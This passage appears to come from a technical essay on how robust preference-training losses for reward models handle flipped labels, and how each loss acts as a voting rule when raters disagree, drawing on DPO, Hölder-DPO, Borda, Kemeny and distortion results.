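pull(m) = σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

The proof that this removes the bias takes one step. Suppose the correct label gives a margin of m. With probability 1 − ε the program sees that label, and with probability ε it sees the reverse, with a margin of −m. In the average of the two losses, the terms in L(−m) cancel. The terms in L(m) add up to

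[(1 − ε)² − ε²] L(m) / (1 − 2ε) = L(m)

because (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. On average, then, training on flipped labels with the robust loss is the same as training on clean labels with the standard one, and the fitted probability returns from 74% to 80%.

Random flips lower the average pull towards the correct answer by ε. The robust loss adds a constant pull of ε/(1 − 2ε) towards the recorded answer for every label. The share of correct labels exceeds the share of flipped ones by 1 − 2ε, so the extra pull towards the correct answer averages ε, which cancels the reduction caused by the flips.

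In the sense of robust statistics, the method is less robust than DPO. With ε = 0.1, a wrong label at a margin of −5 pulls with a strength of 1.12, compared with 0.99 under DPO. The correction relies on other pairs to outweigh the error, and it requires the right ε. It also adds noise. The variance that the flips give to a single pair's loss is

ε(1 − ε)m² / (1 − 2ε)²

At a margin of 5, this is about 3.5 for a flip rate of 10% and 150 for 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the fitted parameters for a simplified class of models. The bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 5 at 40%.

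### Cancelling flips without knowing the rate

A symmetric loss satisfies

loss(m) + loss(−m) = K

for some constant K. Its average over random flips is

(1 − ε)loss(m) + ε loss(−m) = (1 − 2ε)loss(m) + εK

Flips therefore shrink the differences between models and add a constant, but they don't change which model has the lowest average loss. Nobody needs to know ε, as long as it is below one half. Nishimori and colleagues build a method called SymPO on this property by applying a symmetric loss to DPO's implicit scores. They mention three examples, which in their usual forms are:

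- the sigmoid loss, σ(−m), with a pull of σ(m)σ(−m)
- the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 between margins of −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere, with a pull of ½ on the slope and none outside it
- the unhinged loss, 1 − m, with a pull of 1 at every margin.

The sigmoid loss redescends smoothly and the ramp loss abruptly. The unhinged loss does not redescend at all, yet random flips preserve its ranking of models just as well. So a loss can be insensitive to flips on average without reducing the influence of individual outliers. The unhinged loss also has no lower bound, so without some other constraint it rewards ever larger margins. A convex loss can satisfy the symmetry condition only if it is a straight line, so developers who want a symmetric loss with a lower bound must accept a non-convex one.

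Nishimori and colleagues also let the flip rate depend on whether the first or the second response is actually better. The order of the responses is arbitrary, and swapping them reverses the label, so they combine the two rates into a single average. In one of their examples, the first response is better in 80% of pairs and those labels are always right, while half of the remaining labels are wrong, so the overall flip rate is 10%.

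This averaging works if the pairs look alike in either order. The same paper gives the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's. Such a bias can break that condition. The errors then fall only on pairs that GPT-4 should have lost, and shuffling the order does not spread them over the other pairs.

*On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, journal version) proves that a reward which ranks responses correctly is enough for the trained policy to improve on the reference policy. The result does not depend on the size of the gaps between scores, which under the standard loss reflects how divided the raters were.

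### Discounting the pairs that fit badly

Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bad data: responses of low quality, and pairs in which the worse response carries the better mark. They argue that DPO already copes with low-quality responses and designed Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robustifying DPO, for wrongly ranked pairs. Its loss is not a sum over pairs but

−β′ log[average of σ(m)^(1/β′)]

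where β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. In the gradient, each pair keeps its standard pull of σ(−m), multiplied by a weight:

w = σ(m)^(1/β′) / [average of σ(m)^(1/β′)]

A pair gets a low weight if the model assigns it a low probability. Wu and colleagues give an example with two pairs, one with a log probability of −0.1 and the other with −1.0 because its label is flipped. Their weights are about 2 and 0 at β′ = 0.1, and 1.42 and 0.58 at the default of β′ = 1. As β′ grows, both weights approach 1, which gives ordinary DPO. The weighting is in effect a negative tilt, which gives high-loss examples less weight.

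At its default setting, β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is −log[average of σ(m)]. Minimizing it over a whole dataset maximizes the average of σ(m), which also minimizes the average sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(m). The two losses therefore have the same best fit, and Dr. DPO is as insensitive to random flips as the sigmoid loss.

Liang and colleagues combine the logistic and sigmoid losses in ROPO (robust preference optimization). They consider DPO's weighting risky because a wrong label receives the most pull exactly when the model has good grounds to doubt it. Their loss is

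loss(m) = [4α / (1 + α)²] × [L(m) + ασ(−m)]

pull(m) = [4α / (1 + α)²] × σ(−m)[1 + ασ(m)]

The factor in front scales the largest pull to 1. With α = 14, Liang and colleagues' main setting, the pull peaks just below a margin of zero and drops to 0.27 at −5. At more negative margins it stays above 4α/(1 + α)², about 0.25, because the logistic part still contributes after the sigmoid part has faded. They kept the logistic part because it leads to less extreme probabilities, which they suggest "could potentially avoid discrimination against minorities".

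ROPO also alternates training with a filtering step that removes the pairs with the highest losses, 20% of them in the main experiments. This step is harsher than ROPO's loss because a removed pair has no pull. Filtering by loss works only if flipped pairs have noticeably higher losses before training has finished, and Liang and colleagues prove that the sigmoid part of the loss is better suited to this than DPO's loss. For example, suppose 30% of the pairs in a dataset are flipped, and two pairs have the same true preference of 60% to 40% but one of them is flipped. To guarantee that the flipped pair has the higher loss, DPO needs predictions within 4 percentage points of its best fit, while the sigmoid loss needs them only within 50 points of its own.

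A removed pair may contain a useful prompt, such as one written to reduce occupational discrimination. ROPO therefore has the model write new responses to the removed prompts. It pairs each new response with an original one, marks the original as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss back to the dataset.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, derive their method, Hölder-DPO, from a different measure of fit. Minimising the standard loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model. That divergence is very sensitive to contamination, since it contains the logarithm of the model's probability, which becomes hugely negative for a label the model considers almost impossible. They replace it with the density power divergence, which uses a power of the probability instead:

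loss(m) = −(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ)

In their analysis, a flipped pair's contribution is the standard pull multiplied by the model's probability of the label to the power γ:

weight(m) = σ(m)^γ σ(−m)

At their default of γ = 2 and a margin of −5, this is about 0.00004. The loss they actually train with fades slightly differently. The divergence contains an integral over all possible data, which they can't compute, so they substitute an average over the observed pairs. Differentiating the resulting loss gives a pull of

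γ(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ σ(−m)²

which is about 0.00027 at the same margin. Allowing for the constant in front, the two expressions agree in the far tail. With γ = 2 the trained version pulls hardest at a margin of exactly zero, so a pair loses influence both when the model comes to agree with its label and when it comes to disagree.

### Which losses redescend

The table gives each loss's pull at margins of zero and −5, and the limit of that pull in the far tail. The Hölder-DPO row uses the weight from the analysis.

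| Loss | Pull at 0 | Pull at −5 | Limit as the margin falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 148 | none |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.5 | 5.5 | none |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.625 | 1.118 | 1.125 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.5 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.893 | 0.9 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood with flips, ε = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.0066 | 0 |
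| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, before dividing by the average | 0.25 | 0.0066 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.125 | 0.00004 | 0 |

Fujisawa and colleagues turn such limits into a theorem about influence functions. The contamination consists of flipped pairs, and the calculation is the one for an M-estimate, with many parameters instead of one:

influence = −(average curvature)⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on the flipped pair)

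The average curvature is a matrix that describes how strongly the clean data resist a change to the parameters in each direction. It does not depend on the flipped pair, so the pair affects the result only through its gradient, which is the pull multiplied by the margin's sensitivity to the parameters. Fujisawa and colleagues then let the flipped pair's margin fall without limit.

Under DPO the pull tends to 1. If the gradient of the model's log probabilities never exceeds a constant C, the influence stays below a fixed multiple of C but does not vanish, so DPO is bounded but not redescending. Conservative and robust DPO behave the same way, with the pull tending to 1 − ε and (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) respectively. Under IPO the influence is infinite. Under Hölder-DPO the additional factor σ(m)^γ takes the influence to zero, so the method redescends. These results agree with the slopes.

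Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's pull by σ(m)^(1/β′), which tends to zero as m becomes very negative. The loss is therefore redescending, although Fujisawa and colleagues classify it as bounded but not redescending and present Hölder-DPO as the first alignment loss with a provable redescending property.

The discrepancy comes from the average in the denominator of the weight. The proof begins with a gradient in which that average is over the whole dataset, as Wu and colleagues define it, but the theorem averages over only the flipped pairs. With a single flipped pair, the theorem's weight is a number divided by itself, so it equals 1 at any margin and makes Dr. DPO look identical to DPO.

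With the original denominator, the result reverses and Dr. DPO does redescend. The average is the same positive number for every pair, so it cancels from the condition that the gradients sum to zero at the best fit. A flipped pair then contributes the margin's sensitivity multiplied by σ(m)^(1/β′)σ(−m), which is Hölder-DPO's weight with γ = 1/β′. Dr. DPO with β′ = 0.5 therefore redescends at the same rate as Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, and at its default β′ it redescends more slowly. If the two methods perform differently in experiments, the reason can't be that only one of them redescends.

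The mistaken version does describe a program that computes the average over a small batch of pairs. Such a program gives a flipped pair a low weight only if better-fitting pairs are in the same batch, so in a batch of one the weight is exactly 1.

Nor was Dr. DPO the first, since the likelihood that Christiano and colleagues used seven years earlier also redescends.

The theorem also assumes that a constant C caps how sensitive the log probabilities are to the parameters. A DPO margin starts at zero and, under this cap, can move away from it at most in proportion to the distance the parameters have travelled, so no pair in a given trained model can have an infinitely negative margin. The limit is better read as describing how the weight behaves at large margins.

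Without the cap, DPO's influence is unbounded. Suppose a reward model has one parameter b, currently equal to 1, and computes the margin as b times a difference x between the responses. A pair that contradicts the model pulls on b with a strength of 0.993 × 5, or about 5, when x = −5, and with a strength of 50 when x = −50. This is the leverage problem of ordinary regression. Under the sigmoid loss, the strength is 0.03 at x = −5 and almost zero at x = −50, because the pull shrinks exponentially while the leverage grows in proportion to x. A redescending loss can therefore limit the effect of leverage, provided that the extreme pair contradicts the model.

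That protection makes the result depend more on how training begins. With γ = 2, Hölder-DPO's weight at a margin of zero is about 2,800 times its weight at −5. If early ratings push a correctly labelled pair down to −5, the pair's own gradient will do almost nothing to raise its margin again. DPO's usual starting point reduces this problem because every label begins with the same weight. But when a reward model continues from an earlier round of training, a redescending loss gives ratings that contradict that round less influence from the start.

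## The collective choice each loss makes when people disagree

A loss function that turns many people's choices into one set of scores is also a voting rule. We can identify the rule by finding the scores at which the pulls balance, as we did for the estimates from 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10.

### One pair, sixty against forty

Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies to the panicking presenter. Sixty prefer the gentle reply and forty the blunt one, and all of them mean it. If the gentle reply's score is higher by m, sixty ratings have a margin of m and forty have a margin of −m. The total loss is lowest where

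60 × pull(m) = 40 × pull(−m)

Training therefore settles where each minority rating pulls 1.5 times as hard as each majority rating.

Under the logistic loss, the ratio pull(−m)/pull(m) is e^m, which equals 1.5 at m = log 1.5, or about 0.405. At that margin, the model gives the gentle reply odds of 1.5 to 1, the same as the vote. Under the exponential loss, the ratio is e^(2m), so the best margin is half as large, about 0.203. A squared loss with target t has pulls of t − m and t + m, and the best margin is 0.2t, or 0.1 for IPO's target of ½. The three margins differ, but each grows with the majority, so anyone who knows the loss can work out the vote from the scores.

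The hinge loss gives the same margin for a majority of 51 out of 100 as for a majority of 99, so the majority's size can't be recovered from the margin. Between margins of −1 and 1, every rating pulls with a strength of 1. The sixty ratings therefore outweigh the forty until the margin reaches 1, where the majority's ratings no longer have any effect.

Symmetric losses go further. Because loss(m) and loss(−m) add up to a constant, pull(m) and pull(−m) are equal at every margin. The larger side wins everywhere, and under the sigmoid loss the gap grows without limit. (The ramp loss becomes flat at a margin of 1, so any margin from there upwards is equally good.)

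| Loss | Best margin at 51 to 49 | At 60 to 40 | At 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Exponential | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.04 | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.51 | no limit |
| Likelihood with flips, ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.51 | no limit |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.32 | 2.04 | 4.79 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | no limit | no limit | no limit |

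The differences become much larger once the scores shape a policy. At β = 0.1, a 51 to 49 vote for the gentle reply multiplies its odds by about 1.5 under the logistic loss and about 22,000 under the hinge loss.

ROPO lies between the two kinds of rule. When the gentle reply gets 60 votes in 100, ROPO's fitted probability for it is 88%. The logistic part of the loss keeps the blunt reply's probability above zero, but at 12% it is far below that reply's 40% share of the vote.

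### A fading pull does not always mean majority rule

It would be natural to expect a redescending loss to ignore the forty, since it reduces the pull of any rating that strongly contradicts the model. Hölder-DPO shows that this depends on more than the tail. Write q = σ(m) for the probability the model gives to the gentle reply. At the default of γ = 2, the loss that Fujisawa and colleagues minimise is −(3q² − 2q³) for a rater who chose that reply. For a rater who chose the blunt reply, 1 − q takes the place of q, and multiplying out gives

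3(1 − q)² − 2(1 − q)³ = 1 − (3q² − 2q³)

The two losses add up to −1 at every margin, so Hölder-DPO at its default setting is a symmetric loss. Its best fit gives the gentle reply a probability of 1 whether the vote is 60/40 or 51/49.

At γ = 1 the loss for a rater who chose the gentle reply is (1 − q)² − 1. The average over the hundred raters is

0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q² − 1

which is lowest at q = 0.6. The loss reproduces the vote exactly, even though its pull still fades to zero in the tail. In general the ratio of the minority's pull to the majority's is e^((2−γ)m), so for γ below 2 the best margin is 0.405/(2 − γ). It doubles to 0.81 at γ = 1.5 and grows without limit as γ approaches 2.

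The exact density power divergence, from which Fujisawa and colleagues derived their loss, does not have this problem. Applied to the two possible labels of one pair, it is, up to a constant,

γ[q^(1+γ) + (1 − q)^(1+γ)] − (1 + γ)[0.6q^γ + 0.4(1 − q)^γ]

and its slope with respect to q is

γ(1 + γ)(q − 0.6)[q^(γ−1) + (1 − q)^(γ−1)]

The last bracket is always positive, so for any γ the slope is zero only at q = 0.6. This version also redescends. With γ = 2, its pull falls from 0.75 at a margin of zero to 0.04 at −5. Majority rule results when the training program replaces the sum over both possible labels with an average over the observed labels. Fujisawa and colleagues list this "coarse approximation" among the limitations of their method but don't discuss its effect on a divided vote.

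Majority rule may well have helped in the experiments, where the dissent was artificial. In a film-review task with 40% of the labels flipped, 64% of the pairs the method marked as mislabelled had actually been flipped when γ was 1, compared with 93% when γ was 2.

Robust DPO and the likelihood with flips make the same point from the other side. Only the likelihood with flips redescends, yet both fit a vote share p with the same probability:

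q = (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For the 60/40 vote and ε = 0.1, this is 62.5%. The losses treat some of the forty minority voters as people who meant to choose the gentle reply. If a developer set ε to 0.4, both losses would treat the vote as unanimous.

The margin m that best fits a divided vote depends on how the loss's pulls at m and −m compare. The far tail matters only if the margin reaches it, which might happen in training. If other data have already pushed the margin to 5, the logistic loss pulls it back towards 0.405 with a net strength of 0.39 per rater, while Hölder-DPO with γ = 1 pulls about 75 times more weakly. Both losses have the same best fit, but training with Hölder-DPO could easily stop before reaching it.

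### Several replies and the Borda count

Every loss in the table ranks the majority's choice first when there are only two replies, but different losses can also produce different rankings when there are three or more.

Suppose raters compare every pair of replies equally often and training can set each score freely. At the best fit under the logistic loss, the slopes for each reply a cancel, which means

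sum over b of σ(s_a − s_b) = sum over b of P(a preferred to b)

where both sums run over all replies, and a reply's comparison with itself counts as ½. The left side rises with a's score. The right side is a's total share of wins. The replies with the highest scores are therefore those that win the largest share of their comparisons, which is the ranking by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for preference training with any hidden context, including the rater's identity.

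The argument holds for any convex loss whose pulls at m and −m add up to a constant, which is 1 for the logistic loss. The squared loss also meets this condition, as do conservative and robust DPO, whose corrections only shift the pull by a constant.

A high Borda count does not always mean that people benefit most. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of reader who want summaries of different lengths:

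| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The short and long summaries are worth more to readers on average. But if each reader chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it has the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion. Type A's strong preference for a long summary has little effect on the count, because a rater casts only one vote per comparison, however much they prefer one option.

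With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces all three lengths equally often, a policy trained on the average rewards would make a short summary about 28 times as likely as a medium one. DPO instead makes the medium summary about 14% more likely than the short one. Majority rule would do even worse here, because the medium summary narrowly wins both of its comparisons and a symmetric loss would train the policy to always produce it.

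Borda counts also depend on which alternatives are in the data. In another example from the same paper, two equally common types have different favourite replies, and a third reply is everyone's second choice. When the third reply's share of the sampled responses rises from 2% to 4%, DPO's ranking of the two favourites reverses, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the data are unlimited.

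The researchers looked for similar effects in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, and the researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Each group ranked the answer with the highest Borda count only second or third. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative also changed which answer ranked first overall.

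### When replies share parameters

A real reward model cannot set each score freely, because the same parameters produce all of them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case. A list of numbers, called features, describes each reply, and its score is a weighted sum of those features. Each rater also ranks replies by a weighted sum, with weights of their own. The researchers then check two requirements, or axioms, from the theory of voting:

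- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one reply to another, it must receive the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce it, the scores must produce it too.

A convex loss can provably violate both axioms if it is lower at some margin than at zero and either never rises with the margin or is strictly convex. These conditions cover the logistic, exponential, squared and hinge losses. The result is surprising because every standard voting method satisfies Pareto optimality when it can output any ranking.

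The proof first shows that if a convex loss is lower at some positive margin than at 0, its tail must rise without limit as the margin falls. The logistic loss, for example, is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.13 at a margin of 2. Outside that interval, a convex curve cannot drop below the straight line through the two points, and that line keeps rising as the margin falls. At a margin of −10 the line reaches 3.5, so the loss must be at least that high (it is 10).

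When raters disagree about a pair, the total loss includes that pair in both directions, so a tail like this penalizes a large gap between the two replies' scores whichever reply scores higher. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) interpret this as a budget on the size of the weights. Comparisons between very different replies, or along directions that are common in the data, have the most influence on how that budget is used.

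They show what a budget can do with an example that has only one rater. Suppose the rater's weights on two features are 0.5 and 1, and the replies have these features:

| Reply | Features | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 |
| C | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 |

The rater ranks them A, C, B. If the model's weights must have a total length of 1, the logistic loss is lowest at weights of about 1.00 and 0.004. The first feature gets nearly all the weight because A differs from B about 70 times as much as C does. With these weights, C scores below B, even though the only rater prefers C to B.

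Ge and colleagues' own counterexample needs no explicit limit. Two groups of raters rank three replies in opposite orders, and each reply has a near-copy. The groups agree on only one comparison: both prefer the third reply's copy to the third reply. For the logistic loss, the best compromise on the disputed comparisons uses almost only the first feature. The copy is slightly worse on that feature, so it gets the lower score even though both groups prefer it. The fit also contradicts the majority, since the larger group's ranking agrees with the majority on every pair.

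A flatter tail would not be enough to fix this. Ge and colleagues also prove that every rule that uses only the direction of each majority can violate Pareto optimality when scores are linear. So can the linear version of the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the raters. Their remedy scores each option by how many others it beats by majority, as the Copeland rule does. It then fills the ranking one place at a time, choosing the highest-scoring option that some set of weights could put there without overriding a unanimous preference. This satisfies both axioms, but it requires solving a series of linear programs instead of minimising a loss.

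Free scores avoid the Pareto failure because they rank replies by Borda count. If everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to a third reply also prefers a to that reply. So a wins at least as often as b against every third reply, and it always beats b, which gives it the higher Borda count.

It is less clear how flexible a model has to be for this to apply. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure persists when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Their construction needs more replies to cause a failure as the model becomes more flexible, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. These worst cases prove that a violation is possible, but they don't establish how often one occurs in a large reward model trained on ordinary data.

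They also find a partial remedy that changes the data, not the loss. If the differences between compared replies point in all directions equally often and have equal lengths, no direction gets more than its share of influence. Linear rewards then satisfy Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, though majority consistency can still fail.

The Pareto failure requires unanimity, which is rare among hundreds of raters. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with training based on written principles, where each principle is treated as a voter. With principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, one reply is often better than another on every principle, and a reward model that scores the better reply lower is clearly wrong.

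### Losses designed as voting rules

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes choosing the voting rule first and then building a loss for it. It offers differentiable losses for the Kemeny and Copeland rules, so either can be used with gradient descent. If one option beats each of the others by majority, both rules always rank it first, while Borda may not.

Their Soft Kemeny loss is the sigmoid loss with an adjustable temperature τ:

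loss(m) = σ(−m/τ)

As τ approaches zero, the sigmoid loss becomes 1 for each rating that contradicts the scores and 0 for each that agrees, so minimising it means minimising disagreements. If training can set every score freely, τ doesn't need to be small. Adding independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score produces a random ranking, and the sigmoid loss on a rating is the probability that this ranking contradicts it. The total loss is then an expected number of disagreements, which cannot be lower than the number for the best single ranking. Dr. DPO has the same best fit as the sigmoid loss at its default setting, so with free scores it also follows the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements.

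The Soft Copeland loss is

loss(m) = −tanh[b(σ(m/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)m²

where b controls how quickly the first term levels off and λ keeps the margins finite. An and colleagues prove that it gives each pair considered alone the majority's direction. Their further result, that a smoothed Copeland score approaches a count of wins and losses, concerns the wins that the learned scores imply, and these need not match the majorities among raters.

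The loss itself seems to follow a different rule, the Kemeny rule. When b is large and λ is small, the first term is −1 for agreement and +1 for disagreement, so minimising it again means minimising disagreements. The two rules can choose different winners when majorities form a cycle, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

An and colleagues also describe the hinge and exponential losses as "Borda-like". For the hinge loss, this holds only while no two scores differ by more than 1. Its pulls at m and −m add up to 2 within that range and to 1 beyond it, which can change the winner. Suppose there are eight replies, and reply A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Five good replies tie with one another and always beat the remaining two. Each good reply wins an average of 4.4 out of seven comparisons and A wins 4.2, so the Borda count places all five above A. The hinge loss is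 lowest when A scores 2, the five good replies 1 and the other two 0, which puts the majority's choice first. The exponential loss is also only approximately Borda-like, because its pulls add up to a nearly constant amount only when the margins are small.

The paper's summary of which rules satisfy which axioms has a similar problem. It lists linear Kemeny and rules based on majority directions as Pareto optimal. This is true with free scores, but it contradicts what Ge and colleagues proved for linear scores.

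The experiments use simulated votes on five, seven or nine options, with one free score per option. Soft Copeland usually found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, but was less reliable when options were nearly tied. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the logistic loss did. When An and colleagues mixed groups of raters with different utilities, the logistic loss often failed to choose the option that beat all the others, while Soft Kemeny always chose it.

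The logistic loss also missed the Kemeny ranking when the votes came from a single consistent set of utilities. In that case, better options win more often against every opponent, so Borda and Kemeny agree. This error must come from something other than the voting rules, such as sampling noise or incomplete training, which may also have affected the other comparisons.

### How much average satisfaction a rule can lose

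Following the majority is sometimes the right way to serve people well on average. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) replace the logistic loss with one that counts only whether the scores agree with each choice. They prove that if people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average, the majority in every pair favours the option with the higher average utility. When the scores are linear, the logistic loss can rank the two options wrongly even with this symmetry, because it gives less weight to people with strong and consistent preferences.

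To test this, they trained on choices from simulated personas, called digital twins, calibrated to real people. They did not require the personas' tastes to be symmetric. The learned scores contradicted the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, down from 12% under the standard method.

Symmetry is a strong assumption, and the summary-length example violates it. So does a simpler case from Aouad and colleagues, in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit of utility and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the strong preference is worth 10 units, the first option wins about 51% of the choices. The logistic loss and the majority rule both choose it, even though it leaves people 2.3 units worse off on average than the other option would.

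Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad such losses can get. They define distortion as the average utility of the best policy available divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(κ[u(x) − u(y)])

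The constant κ measures how reliably raters choose the option they prefer. When κ is very large, they always choose it, so their choices no longer show how strongly they prefer it.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose κ = 5, and one rater in ten values a particular reply at 1 and all others at 0. The other nine value that reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.044. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one then cancel, and every comparison comes out 50 to 50. The particular reply has an average utility of 0.1, compared with about 0.04 for the rest, but the data look like coin flips whichever reply is the valuable one. No loss function can find it from one comparison per rater. Gölz and colleagues show that in the worst case this costs any method a factor of at least

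(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

which is 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.53 at κ = 5 and close to κ/2 when κ is large.

The Borda count does worse, and therefore so do RLHF and DPO. When nothing limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy, their distortion is at most the square of this bound, and for large κ it is at least about κ, twice the unavoidable amount.

The penalty for leaving the reference policy can make the outcome much worse. Suppose κ = 10 and there are three replies, a, b and c. Nearly all raters value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but two in 10,000 value only b, at 1. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but the votes of that small minority let b beat c slightly more often than a does. If c appears in the data at least about 21,000 times as often as a or b, the logistic loss gives b a higher score than a. If the reference policy also almost never produces c, the penalty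 limits the trained policy to a and b, and it will choose b, although a has about 500 times the average utility.

In this family of examples, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with κ. The examples depend on training comparisons that are very different from what the policy produces. For comparisons drawn from the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues have only a weaker lower bound of about κ and leave the exact distortion open.

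Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't fit scores, reaches the unavoidable minimum in every setting studied. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy within the same distance of the reference policy. The policy with the highest average utility is one of these opponents, and winning at least half of the comparisons against it is enough to guarantee the bound.

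That guarantee covers the population as a whole, so a particular group can still be badly served. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend it to many overlapping groups, provided the system knows which groups a user belongs to and can vary its answers by group. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the policy is allowed to serve, the group's distortion approaches 1 as the data grow.

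## Why a loss cannot tell a mistake from a dissent

A flatter tail discounts every rating that strongly contradicts the model. Such ratings have four possible sources:

- A mistake is a rating that differs from the rater's own preference, for example because they clicked on the wrong reply. It produces a label flip.
- A near-tie is a rating by someone with little or no preference between the two responses, who could just as easily have chosen the other.
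- Dissent is a rating that correctly reports its rater's view when most people hold a different one.
- A poisoned rating is one that someone submits to steer the model, whether or not it matches what they prefer.

The definitions apply to single ratings because one person can produce several kinds. Suppose a rater who generally likes blunt advice reaches the panicking presenter at the end of a long session and clicks on a reply without reading because she is tired. If she picks the blunt one, the rating still matches her view, so it counts as dissent. If she picks the gentle one, the rating is a mistake, although it agrees with the majority and so doesn't look unusual. A developer who removes her from the dataset for carelessness also loses her real dissent.

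Unclear instructions also make it hard to tell a mistake from a dissent. Raters often have to pick the more helpful response, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who reads it as actionable may well choose the blunt reply. To classify her rating, the developer would have to explain the intended meaning and ask again. If she changes her answer, she had misunderstood the question, and better instructions would have prevented the mistake. If she insists that practical advice is what helps a panicking person, she disagrees with the majority about what help is, and her rating is dissent.

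Dissent can also be prejudiced. Suppose the presenter mentions that she is a woman, and one reply adds that women are naturally nervous speakers. A rater who sincerely prefers that reply has reported a preference correctly. The developer may have excellent reasons to exclude the preference because of its content, but it still isn't a recording error. If most raters shared the prejudice, a method for removing errors wouldn't help, because the ratings that contradicted the model would come from the people who objected to the prejudice.

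### Two populations with the same votes

Two hypothetical populations compare a gentle reply with a blunt one. In the first, everyone prefers the gentle reply, but one click in five lands on the blunt one by mistake. In the second, nobody misclicks, but 80% of people prefer the gentle reply and 20% the blunt one. Each person rates the pair once, and the dataset omits their names. Both populations give the gentle reply 80% of the votes on average, and any particular sequence of votes is equally likely in both. Whichever loss it minimises, a training program that receives only the votes will therefore produce the same models with the same probabilities for both populations. A billion more ratings would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not show which population produced the votes.

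Mixtures of the two fit just as well. If a share d of people prefers the blunt reply and flips affect a share e of all ratings, the gentle reply's share of the votes, s, satisfies

(1 − 2d)(1 − 2e) = 2s − 1

For s = 0.8, the right side is 0.6. The equation then holds with no dissent and 20% flips, with 20% dissent and no flips, or with 10% dissent and 12.5% flips, and exchanging d and e doesn't change it. The same votes could also come from near-ties, if everyone leaned only slightly towards the gentle reply and chose it four times in five, or from poisoning, if saboteurs cast all the votes for the blunt one.

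Strong preferences can look like indifference. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of two raters, one who really likes iced coffee and one who prefers it hot. When their choices go into one dataset without names, many comparisons come out close to 50/50, although neither rater is undecided.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about who gave which rating, no M-estimator can consistently estimate how much the gap between two responses' rewards varies from person to person. This holds whether the loss has a steep, flat or redescending tail. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), pooled comparisons do identify how often a rater from the pool would prefer one response to another.

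If flips were equally common on every pair, the data would limit how common they could be. For example, if only 1% of raters chose the wrong answer to an arithmetic question, the flip rate could be at most 1%, so most of a 20% minority on another prompt would have to come from something else. But people probably slip more often on some pairs than on others, for instance when two long responses look alike. If the flip rate can vary between prompts, a low rate on the arithmetic question doesn't limit the rate on other prompts.

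### What flip correction does to a real minority

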